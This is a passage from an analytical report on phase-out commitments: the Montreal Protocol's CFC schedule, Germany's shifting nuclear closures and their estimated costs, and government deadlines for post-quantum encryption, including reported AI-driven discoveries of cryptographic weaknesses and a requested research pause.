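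Countries could ask for exceptions to the phase-out dates. Members could allow further production for a use that was necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, if there was no acceptable alternative. Asthma inhalers were the main example, and some countries received exemptions for them for more than a decade after 1996. Without such exemptions, the difficulty of replacing inhalers could have become an argument for delaying the whole phase-out.

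### DuPont and the substitutes

In 1974 DuPont told Congress that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. This was an early if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated protective step if a stated sign of danger appears. But DuPont would decide what counted as credible. On 4 March 1988, nearly six months after governments signed the treaty, DuPont's chairman wrote to three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The panel on northern ozone loss reported on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out production.

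DuPont had commercial reasons to accept limits on CFCs, as sceptics point out. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it could expect to sell newer chemicals at higher prices if the law banned the old ones. It also preferred an international agreement to American rules that wouldn't have applied to its foreign rivals. These motives help to explain why it endorsed international limits in 1986. But the evidence probably mattered too, because DuPont was still resisting deep cuts early in March 1988 and dropped its opposition within days of the panel's report.

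DuPont had cut back its work on CFC substitutes when new rules seemed unlikely, and in 1986 it said that it could have alternatives ready in about five years if the market would pay for them. By early 1989, according to the treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel, fifteen CFC producers were jointly sponsoring a study of whether the alternatives were environmentally acceptable. The binding schedule helped to create the alternatives that made compliance affordable. This history supports the theoretical point that companies do little to develop a substitute when they expect the government to give way.

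### Forecast costs and actual costs

The treaty limited the production of new CFCs but let people keep running their old refrigerators on existing or recycled coolant. Industry groups warned in the late 1980s that CFCs were essential to American equipment worth $135 billion, but most of that equipment was never at risk.

In 1997 the economist Hart Hodges collected later estimates of the cost of cutting CFCs. In 1988 the EPA had expected a 50 per cent cut over ten years to cost $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 its estimate had fallen to $2.45, even though the goal was now a complete phase-out by 1996, which should have been harder. Carmakers had expected new air conditioners to add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a car, but the later estimates were $40 to $400. Electronics companies found that they could clean some circuit boards with soapy water and that others didn't need cleaning.

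These comparisons are limited because the EPA's second figure was still an estimate and Hodges was writing for a think tank that wanted to show businesses exaggerate the cost of regulation. Owners of older cars also had to pay far more for coolant or convert their air conditioners. The high price created a black market, and in the mid-1990s customs officials in Miami reportedly ranked only cocaine above CFCs among smuggled goods. Still, the phase-out went faster than planned, without the disruption that industry had forecast.

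The switch away from CFCs later created another problem. Many manufacturers replaced them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and so do not deplete ozone in this way, but many HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Members agreed to reduce HFCs in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. The original controls still helped the climate overall, because CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases. The IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, cites estimates that these controls will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050.

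### The world without the treaty

In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA modelled an atmosphere in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing by 3 per cent a year. The simulated world had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. Summer levels of the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled at middle northern latitudes.

The simulation is reliable on what the chemicals would have done, but not on how people would have responded. Governments and consumers would surely have cut back at some point as the losses grew. The treaty's benefit is the difference between what happened and that later, more hurried response, which nobody can measure precisely. Because the gases last so long, though, even a ten-year delay would have caused decades of extra damage.

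The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

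The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles. The US weather and ocean agency, NOAA (2026), attributed its size to an unusually strong ring of polar winds. Newman said it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) instead compared how ozone changed across altitudes and months with the pattern that models predict from falling chlorine, and attributed the recovery to the cuts with 95 per cent confidence.

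An old exemption may delay the ozone layer's recovery. The treaty does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators expected this use to decline and very little of the gas to leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes an April 2026 study that found this use grew instead, by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. About 3.6 per cent of the gas leaks, rather than the assumed 0.5 per cent. At current rates, the leaks could delay recovery at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years.

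### How far the model transfers

Campaigners and officials soon proposed the treaty as a model. Lieberman's *Doomsday Déjà vu*, a critical paper from a free-market think tank, quotes Al Gore's prediction that many of the treaty's innovations would apply directly to an agreement on greenhouse gases. Climate negotiators have achieved much less, and the usual explanation is that CFCs were an easier problem, because a few chemical companies made nearly all CFCs, while every country burns fossil fuels.

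CFC cuts were also unusually attractive to the United States, which had the most influence over the talks. In 1988 the EPA estimated that the treaty would bring the country benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if the United States had acted alone, it would have gained an estimated $1.4 trillion. These figures depend on assumptions about the distant future, but even if they were wrong by a factor of 50, the benefits of acting alone would still have exceeded the costs. A government that expects to lose by acting alone needs much stronger assurances that other countries will act too.

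The same treaty members, using the same procedures, moved much more slowly when the substitutes were worse. American strawberry and tomato growers, for example, had no equally good replacement for methyl bromide. Richer countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, but that year the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its 1991 level, and some exemptions continued for another decade. A schedule can encourage companies to look for a substitute, as it did with CFCs, but cannot guarantee they will find one.

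Compliance was easier to check than it would be for most technologies, including AI, because CFCs can be measured in the air. In 2018 scientists at NOAA and elsewhere reported that the concentration of CFC-11 was falling more slowly than it would have if countries had been reporting their production honestly. Other researchers traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions had dropped sharply by 2019.

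Even this evidence depends on continued monitoring. Atmospheric measurements of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas and by-product of chemical manufacturing, still do not match what countries report. In November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, members responded by encouraging one another to share data voluntarily. They could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, or on further measures against illegal trade. Two months earlier, Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) had reported the World Meteorological Organization's warning that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery.

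## Germany's nuclear phase-out

The members of the Montreal Protocol tightened their schedule as scientists reported new evidence, but German governments moved the closing dates of the country's nuclear power stations three times between 2010 and 2022, mostly for other reasons. By the time a majority of Germans wanted to keep the last reactors, the fuel was running out and the operators were preparing to dismantle them.

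### Four changes of plan

Germans had protested against nuclear power since the 1970s, and fallout from the Chernobyl accident of 1986 strengthened the opposition. In 1998 the Social Democrats formed a government with the Greens, a party that grew partly out of those protests. The government reached an agreement with the reactors' owners in June 2000, and parliament made it law in 2002. The law banned new nuclear power stations and gave each existing reactor an allowance of electricity it could still produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. Owners could transfer allowances between reactors, much as American companies could trade theirs for CFCs. At normal output, the last reactor would have closed around 2022.

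This law followed a change of government, not a new finding about German reactors. The accident that worried people most had happened 14 years earlier. Critics later accused the owners of running old reactors slowly so that their allowances would outlast the 2009 election. If so, the owners correctly guessed that a later government would relax the limits, which is the problem of time inconsistency. In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's new coalition with the pro-business Free Democrats gave the older reactors eight more years and the newer ones fourteen. It cited electricity prices and the climate as its reasons, and had no new evidence that the reactors were safer.

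On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Within days Merkel's government suspended the extension and took eight of Germany's seventeen reactors offline. On 30 June parliament voted to close those eight permanently and the other nine by the end of 2022.

This time the evidence had changed, though only slightly for Germany. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design that Western countries did not use, whereas Fukushima's reactors were of American design and in a rich country. Fukushima was also the second accident of the highest severity in roughly 14,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. But a tsunami like the one that caused it could not have struck a German plant. In May 2011 Germany's Reactor Safety Commission reported that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power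 loss, although some of the oldest had no proven protection against even a small aircraft crash. An ethics commission appointed by Merkel concluded that Fukushima had changed people's perception of the risk but not the risk itself, and still recommended closing the reactors within a decade. The politics had changed far more than the evidence. According to *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020), about 250,000 people joined protests in the days and weeks after the accident.

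In 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine and cut its gas deliveries to Germany. The reactors' safety had not changed, but closing them now looked much more costly. After a long dispute within the coalition, Chancellor Olaf Scholz decided in October that the last three could run for three and a half months past their planned closing date. They closed on 15 April 2023. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59 per cent of respondents thought the closure was wrong.

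### What generated the power instead

Estimating the cost of closing Germany's reactors requires estimating what would have happened if they had stayed open. Jarvis and colleagues began by comparing hours with similar electricity demand in the year before and the year after the first closures. Nuclear output fell by about 5 gigawatts, and coal and gas plants replaced most of the lost power. This comparison becomes unreliable over longer periods, because fuel prices changed and other plants opened and closed.

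For the later years they used a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on about 4.5 million hourly observations from 2015 to 2017 to predict how hard each power plant would run, given demand, weather, fuel costs and the availability of other plants. They treated each connection to a neighbouring country as a power plant. On data held back from training, the model's predictions accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in plants' annual output.

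Jarvis and colleagues then ran the model twice for the years 2010 to 2017, once with actual conditions and once assuming that the ten reactors closed by 2017 had kept running at about 80 per cent of capacity, which left less demand for the remaining plants to meet. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the phase-out. On average, the closures removed 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear power a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 of these, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, while lignite (brown coal) replaced most of the rest.

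| Yearly effect of the phase-out | Cost in billions of 2017 dollars |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 |
| Extra cost of producing and importing power | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Accident risk and waste avoided | −0.2 |
| Total (figures do not add up exactly because of rounding) | 12.2 |

The largest item is the cost of about 1,100 extra deaths a year, each valued at $7.9 million. At about $3 million per death, the figure the OECD uses for Germany, the total falls to $6.4 billion. Jarvis and colleagues also estimated the deaths using pollution monitors near the plants, which roughly halved the cost of the deaths to $4.3 billion. They prefer the higher figure because the monitor method covered fewer pollutants and only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant.

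The journal version by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) puts the social cost at €3–8 billion a year. Exchange rates explain little of the difference from the working paper's $12.2 billion, which was worth about €11 billion in 2017. The published version extends the data to 2019 and, as Deschenes (2022) notes in *Out of phase*, takes account of faster investment in renewable energy. But the estimated increase in carbon dioxide emissions hardly changed, from 13 per cent in the working paper to about 11 per cent in the published version, according to a summary by Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025) in *Nuclear phase-out*. This suggests that the lower cost estimate comes mostly from putting a lower value on the damage rather than from finding much less pollution. The estimate of 1,100 deaths comes from the working paper and should not be combined with the published cost range.

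Other estimates vary even more. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* attributes 5,800 deaths to the closures. In *Graveyard silence or calm before the storm?*, the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet counts almost 20,000 deaths by 2023. Its revised report, *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, attributes about 24,000 deaths to increased coal burning.

### Electricity prices and deaths in Japan

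Closing reactors can also kill people by making electricity more expensive. Japan stopped all of its reactors after Fukushima and burned more fossil fuel, which raised prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* that people responded by using less electricity, and that more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident.

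Neidell and colleagues counted 1,232 deaths from the evacuation after the accident and a projected 130 from radiation. They thought higher prices had probably killed more people within four years than the accident did, if their results held for the whole country. In the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), they kept the finding about cold weather but left the comparison with the accident out of the abstract.

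That comparison does not settle whether Japan should have stopped its reactors. The shutdown was meant to prevent another accident, so the deaths from higher prices need to be weighed against the deaths another accident might have caused, multiplied by the chance of one.

The effect was probably much smaller in Germany. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the phase-out raised wholesale prices by 3.9 per cent, and wholesale prices make up only about a quarter of what households pay. If suppliers passed on the whole increase, household bills rose by about 1 per cent.

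### The case for closing the reactors

Supporters of the phase-out argue that yearly averages are a poor way to measure rare disasters. Jarvis and colleagues tested this by calculating how likely an accident would have to be to justify the cost of the phase-out. They assumed that the phase-out brought the closures forward from 2032 to 2022, and so reduced nuclear output over the 21 years from 2011 to 2032. At $12 billion a year, the phase-out would cost about $250 billion. To justify that, an accident as costly as the highest estimate for Fukushima, $750 billion, would need to have a one in three chance of happening over the same period. At the published cost of €3–8 billion a year, the required probability is roughly 10 to 25 per cent.

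The actual probability appears to have been far lower. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's reactors have an even chance of producing an accident at least as bad as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of those reactors. If its reactors were as safe as average, the chance of such an accident there over 21 years was about 0.4 to 1 per cent.

An accident in densely populated Germany could also have cost more than Fukushima, where the wind carried most of the radioactive material out to sea. But if the chance of an accident was 1 per cent, the accident would have had to cost about €6.3 trillion, more than Germany's annual GDP, to justify even the lowest published cost of the phase-out.

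The weak point in this argument is the accident probability, which is based on very few events. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) examined whether the worst nuclear accidents are larger than the pattern of smaller ones would predict. Its data came mostly from one generation of reactors, and it left the question of which designs were safest to later research. Someone who distrusts the average, or who thinks money cannot make up for an uninhabitable region, could reasonably pay more to avoid an accident than this calculation allows. However, the paper also warned that attention to nuclear accidents can hide the much larger number of deaths from air pollution.

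Waste is a weaker argument for closing reactors early. Germany still has no permanent store for its most radioactive waste, but it would need one anyway for the waste it already had. When Jarvis and colleagues valued waste and accident risk together at ten times their usual estimate, the benefit of the phase-out rose from $0.2 billion to $2 billion a year, still well below the cost.

The phase-out may also have encouraged renewable energy. After the 2011 decision, Germany raised its target for renewable electricity in 2020 from 30 to 35 per cent. When Jarvis and colleagues credited the phase-out with all of the extra renewable power from the higher target, their estimate of its yearly cost fell from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. Supporters could claim a larger effect, since German demand helped make solar panels cheaper worldwide. But Germany's guaranteed prices for renewable power became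 law in April 2000, two months before the nuclear agreement, so much of the growth in renewables might have happened anyway.

Loiacono and colleagues offer supporters some better evidence. They built a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of other European countries whose emissions had matched Germany's before 2011. Czechia and the Netherlands made up 83 per cent of it. Germany's emissions per person from fossil fuels were clearly higher than synthetic Germany's until 2017, but by 2023 the gap had almost closed, which they attribute to the growth of renewables.

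Despite this result, closing the reactors may still have been doing harm in 2023, because Germany could have burned less coal that year if it had built the same wind and solar farms and kept its reactors. The narrowing gap counts in favour of the phase-out only if the phase-out caused the extra renewables. Loiacono and colleagues conclude that a country closing its reactors should first build enough low-carbon capacity to replace them. Germany did the reverse in 2011, and most of the estimated deaths follow from that choice. It set an end date for coal power only in 2020, and chose 2038.

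### How the closures became hard to undo

The approaching deadline gave the owners good reasons to stop keeping the reactors ready to run beyond it. Reactors normally needed a thorough safety review every ten years, but the law waived the one due in 2019 for plants that were about to close. When ministers considered an extension in March 2022, the missing review became an argument against it. The owners had also planned their last fuel loads to run out around the end of 2022. New fuel has to match a particular reactor and takes more than a year to order and make, so it could not have arrived in time for the winter. The three reactors instead kept running on the fuel left in their cores, at declining power.

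Staffing was another limit, because owners had arranged retirements and new jobs around the closing dates, and training a reactor operator takes years. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, describes a similar loss of experience across the industry. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaply and safely. Nuclear power stayed expensive, which gave people another reason not to build it.

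The legal obstacles to reversing the phase-out also grew. The 2011 law ended each reactor's permission to generate power on a fixed date, and the 2002 ban on licensing new reactors remained in force. By autumn 2024 the authorities had licensed the dismantling of the last three reactors. Parliament can quickly repeal a closing date, but that would not restore a dismantled reactor. In October 2025 demolition crews blew up the two cooling towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria.

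Changing course also cost the government money. In 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld the 2011 closures but ruled that owners deserved compensation for some of the allowances they could no longer use, and for investments they had made because they trusted the 2010 extension, which had lasted only a few months. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies a total of €2.4 billion, and the Swedish company Vattenfall dropped a larger claim before an international tribunal.

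Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the phase-out reduced nuclear plants' operating profits by $1.6 billion a year and raised those of lignite and hard coal plants by about $0.7 billion. The companies that owned the reactors also owned many fossil fuel plants, which offset some of their losses and may have weakened their opposition to it.

Japan kept more of its options open than Germany did. It closed some reactors permanently but left many others intact, and began restarting them in 2015 under stricter safety rules. For those reactors, the shutdown worked as a moratorium that could end once they met the new rules.

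### Reversals elsewhere and the German debate

Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003 and repealed it in May 2025. Tihange 1 and Doel 2 still closed later that year because their owner had spent years preparing to shut them. Two newer reactors will run until 2035 because the government had decided in 2022, before their closing date, to negotiate an extension. South Korea put its phase-out on hold in 2022. Heatmap News reported in December 2026 that pro-nuclear parties were set to lead in Spain, and singled out Germany as the big remaining question (*Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete*).

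Germans are arguing about whether to restart reactors they have begun to dismantle. Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA, 2026) reported that the far-right party Alternative for Germany proposed a restart in March 2026 and that veterans of the anti-nuclear movement were firmly opposed. In June, a group of former plant managers and nuclear engineers told the government that a restart was "technically feasible and sensible" (World Nuclear News, 2026). In November, Euronews (2026) covered another call by experts for a return to nuclear power.

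According to a recent study, Germany could have reactors running again within four years. *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*, a commentary on the study, accepts that a restart is technically possible but argues that it would cost more than it is worth. A restart is harder to justify than keeping the reactors open was in 2022, because it requires replacing whatever the owners have removed, in addition to the fuel, staff and safety review that a working reactor needed. Investors would have to pay for that work before selling any electricity, and they would want protection in case a later government reversed the policy.

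## Deadlines for replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

Governments have set deadlines for replacing the most common forms of public-key encryption because a large enough quantum computer could break them, though nobody has built one yet. In 2026 the US government brought its main deadline forward by about five years.

### How a future computer could read today's messages

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key while others may be listening. In RSA, one of the oldest methods, a user picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product, N. Anyone can use N to scramble a message, but unscrambling it requires the primes. Websites, banks and messaging apps use RSA or a related method based on elliptic curves to set up a secure connection, then encrypt the conversation with a faster conventional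 cipher. RSA and elliptic-curve methods also produce digital signatures, which let a phone check that a software update comes from its maker.

All of this depends on certain mathematical problems being hard, and nobody has proved that they are, as Pimpale points out in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026). For RSA, the problem is to recover the primes from N. In RSA-2048, a common version, N has 617 digits, and no published method lets an ordinary computer factor it in a reasonable time.

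In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to factor a large number N. The method can be illustrated with N = 15. Dividing successive powers of 2 by 15 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8 and 1, and then the pattern repeats, so its period is 4. Raising 2 to half that period gives 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For larger numbers, the two neighbours usually only share factors with N, but an ordinary computer can extract those quickly. The hard step is finding the period, which would take far too long for a 617-digit N if a computer tried one power after another. A quantum computer can process a vast range of powers together and use interference, much as overlapping waves reinforce one another, to reveal the period. A variant of the method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography.

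Post-quantum encryption runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that Shor's method does not solve. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024.

Waiting to replace encryption until a quantum computer can break it would be too late for some secrets, because a spy can copy encrypted traffic today and decrypt it then. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an advisory in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) says that adversaries are already doing this. Upgrading encryption later does not protect copies already made, so the harm is irreversible and may begin years before anyone can see it.

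### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a Canadian researcher who co-founded the security company evolutionQ, expressed the timing problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until a code-breaking quantum computer exists. An organisation should act now if

x + y > z.

Suppose a foreign ministry's cables must stay secret for 10 years, the ministry needs 8 years to replace its encryption, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption is 15 years away. The last cable sent under the old encryption goes out in year 8 and must stay secret until year 18, but a spy who copied it can read it in year 15.

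| Years until the machine exists (z) | What happens to the ministry if it starts today |
|---|---|
| 20 | Every cable stays secret long enough, and the ministry could have waited 2 years |
| 15 | Cables from the last 3 years of the migration become readable too soon |
| 10 | Cables from all 8 years of the migration become readable too soon |
| 7 | So do cables from the 3 years before today, which no migration can now protect |

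The table assumes that spies copy everything and that the ministry uses the old encryption until the last day. Even starting at once may not be enough. If z is 15, the ministry would have to finish in five years instead of eight to protect every cable.

The answer also depends on how long the data must stay secret. A login code that expires in minutes has an x of almost zero, so an 8-year migration would finish in time if the machine were 15 years away. A file that names an informant might have to stay secret for 50 years, and with the same 8-year migration, the inequality would hold for any z below 58.

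Replacing digital signatures is less urgent for the same reason. A forger needs a working quantum computer while people still trust the old signatures, so copying them today gains nothing. Devices such as satellites or industrial controllers are exceptions if their makers built in a signature check that nobody can update.

### When the machine might arrive

Mosca and his colleague Marco Piani have surveyed experts since 2019 on when a quantum computer will be able to factor an RSA-2048 number within 24 hours. In the latest survey, their *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, 26 experts put the chance at an average of 28 to 49 per cent within ten years and 51 to 70 per cent within fifteen. Each expert picked a range of probabilities, and the two figures average the bottoms and the tops of those ranges. A year earlier, the ten-year figures were about 19 to 34 per cent, according to their *Quantum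 Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*.

The survey is weaker evidence than its percentages make it seem. The consultant Marin Ivezic argues in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025: Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?* (2026) that the middle answer covered 30 to 70 per cent, so the average could move noticeably if two or three people changed their answers. None of the respondents was based in China. The surveys of 2019 to 2021 also gave higher odds for the mid-2030s than the latest one, so part of the recent rise only reverses an earlier fall. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that evolutionQ sells products for replacing encryption.

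Estimates of the hardware needed have fallen much more clearly. They count physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, which make so many errors that hundreds must work together as one reliable "logical" qubit. Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated that breaking RSA-2048 in eight hours would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney (2025) reduced this to under a million, with a run of up to a week. He made the same assumptions about the hardware, so the reduction came from better algorithms, better error correction and the longer run.

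Gidney's design saves physical qubits partly by storing idle logical qubits more compactly. Most of the logical qubits are idle at any moment, and each of these 1,280 takes up 430 physical qubits, compared with 1,352 for an active one. The active qubits and the working area add about 350,000, for a total of roughly 900,000. If the idle qubits had needed as much room as the active ones, the total would have been about 2.1 million.

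Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits tenfold again without assuming better hardware. Several teams assumed it in 2026. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (a 2026 review) lists one design with fewer than 100,000 qubits. In October, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* that a machine would need about 23,000 cat qubits, a special type, running for about three days. Most of the team work for Alice & Bob, a company that builds cat qubits. Their estimate requires a qubit to go about 100 years without one of the two main kinds of error, far longer than anyone has measured. If it went only an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits.

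Current quantum computers are far smaller than Gidney's design requires. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts the hardware of 2026 at roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, several hundred times too few. *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms* (2025) reports tests on an IBM machine that factored only 15 and 21, which much smaller machines had factored two decades earlier. The paper calls fears of a near-term threat premature and predicts that machines with a million qubits will take another 10 to 15 years to develop.

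That forecast is sceptical, but the foreign ministry's 18 years extend past even the later date. People who disagree about when a large enough quantum computer will arrive can therefore agree about what to do with long-lived secrets. Gidney endorsed NIST's timetable without expecting one by 2030, because he did not want security to depend on slow progress.

### The deadlines and whom they bind

President Biden set the first American target date in May 2022, with a goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035. In November 2024 NIST published a draft plan to "deprecate" RSA-2048 and methods of similar strength after 2030, meaning that people could still use them at their own risk. The plan would disallow RSA and elliptic curves entirely after 2035.

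President Trump brought the dates forward on 22 June 2026 with an executive order that covers only agencies' most valuable and sensitive systems. These must use post-quantum methods to agree on keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031 (Federal Register, 2026). The later deadline for signatures makes sense because spies gain nothing by copying them before quantum computers can break them. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the order more broadly, as moving the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030.

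| Source of the dates | Dates | Who has to meet them |
|---|---|---|
| NIST draft, 2024 | Deprecate RSA-2048 after 2030, disallow all RSA and elliptic curves after 2035 | Federal agencies, though many companies follow NIST by choice |
| US executive order, 2026 | Keys by end of 2030, signatures by end of 2031 | Civilian agencies, for their most important systems |
| US Department of War, 2026 | Systems able to use new methods by end of 2030, using them by end of 2031 | The armed forces and, in practice, many suppliers |
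| British cyber security centre, 2025 | Plans by 2028, priority systems by 2031, the rest by 2035 | Nobody by law, since this is guidance |
| European roadmap, 2025 | Start by end of 2026, critical infrastructure by end of 2030 | Member states, as a recommendation |

The order does not cover national security systems, which follow the NSA's rules. Otto reports that new equipment for those systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. The Department of War set its own deadlines in a strategy released the day after the order. According to a summary by the law firm Skadden (2026), systems that cannot support the new methods by the end of 2030 must go out of service.

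Private companies face pressure mainly as government suppliers. The order gave officials until 19 December 2026 to propose a rule requiring certain federal contractors to comply by the end of 2030. Skadden expects the requirement to spread from those contractors to much of the economy. Google has set a target of 2029.

These deadlines are weaker commitments than the CFC schedule, which needed a two-thirds vote to cancel. A later president can rewrite an executive order, and this one applies only as far as Congress funds it. It also has no exit rule in case quantum computing stalls. That matters less here than in a research pause, because agencies that switch encryption keep all their services.

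Even the new date is late for some data. If an agency sends data just before the deadline that must stay secret for ten years, the encryption has to hold until the end of 2040, and the surveyed experts thought it more likely than not that a code-breaking machine would exist by about then. The government is also trying to get such a machine built sooner. *Quantum Computing EOs Create Immediate Compliance Deadlines, New Federal Partnership Opportunities* (Cooley, 2026) reports that Trump signed a second order on the same day, which started a coordinated push to develop advanced quantum technology.

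### What migration costs and how far it has got

In July 2024 the White House estimated that moving federal civilian systems to post-quantum encryption would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. The estimate excludes national security systems and the private sector. It also assumed the older deadline. A faster schedule will probably cost more, since agencies will have to replace some equipment before it wears out.

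Suppose this spending only protected against a quantum computer arriving within ten years. If the chance of that is 28 per cent, the survey's lower figure, the spending would be worthwhile if leaving the systems unprotected would then cost more than about $25 billion. An enemy able to read the government's most sensitive files could plausibly do that much damage. But this calculation compares migrating with never migrating. The practical alternative is to migrate later, which would save less money and expose less data than never migrating.

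Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic on its network already used post-quantum methods to agree on keys. A few browser makers and network companies could make that switch through software updates, but signatures, old industrial equipment and government databases are slower to change. NIST's pilot project, which the June order requires, does not have to finish until the end of 2027.

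Cryptocurrencies may be the hardest case, because no central authority can order the change. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that up to 2.3 million bitcoins are both dormant and vulnerable. Many of their owners have lost the keys, so they could not move the coins to safer accounts.

### The request to pause cryptography research

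All these deadlines were based on the assumption that the main threat would be a quantum computer. But in a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers testing unreleased AI models had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the methods, but said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

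The NSA, which had known of the findings for some time, urged operators of national security systems on 2 December to migrate faster. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had discovered the weaknesses, had not finished replacing the vulnerable encryption themselves, and they brought their own migrations forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, 2026). The joint statement two days later did not announce a pause. It said that the companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop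 new attacks.

By then the companies may already have paused. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report of 6 December that Anthropic had held back such work since October, that Google's had nearly stopped in November and that OpenAI had paused too. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published the same day, said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. It also reported that the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

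Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argued against slowing the research. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) supports careful disclosure, with time to fix a weakness before anyone publishes it, but distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself. People trust a cipher because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. She also thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The joint statement cites her argument with approval, although the companies were reportedly observing a pause at the time.

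Recent events support her doubts about containment. OpenAI and Anthropic found their weaknesses separately. In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a widely used elliptic curve in minutes. They kept the design of the attack secret but published a mathematical proof that it existed. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports that another team had published a construction of comparable efficiency by June.

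A short delay can still help organizations that are close to finishing their migration. Delaying an attack by six months adds half a year to z in Mosca's inequality, which could be enough for a company that will finish in mid-2027 but does little for an agency that will finish in 2030. The benefit also depends on how far behind the rivals are and on whether a pause makes theft less likely. If China would reach the same results within weeks, the American companies would gain almost nothing by pausing.

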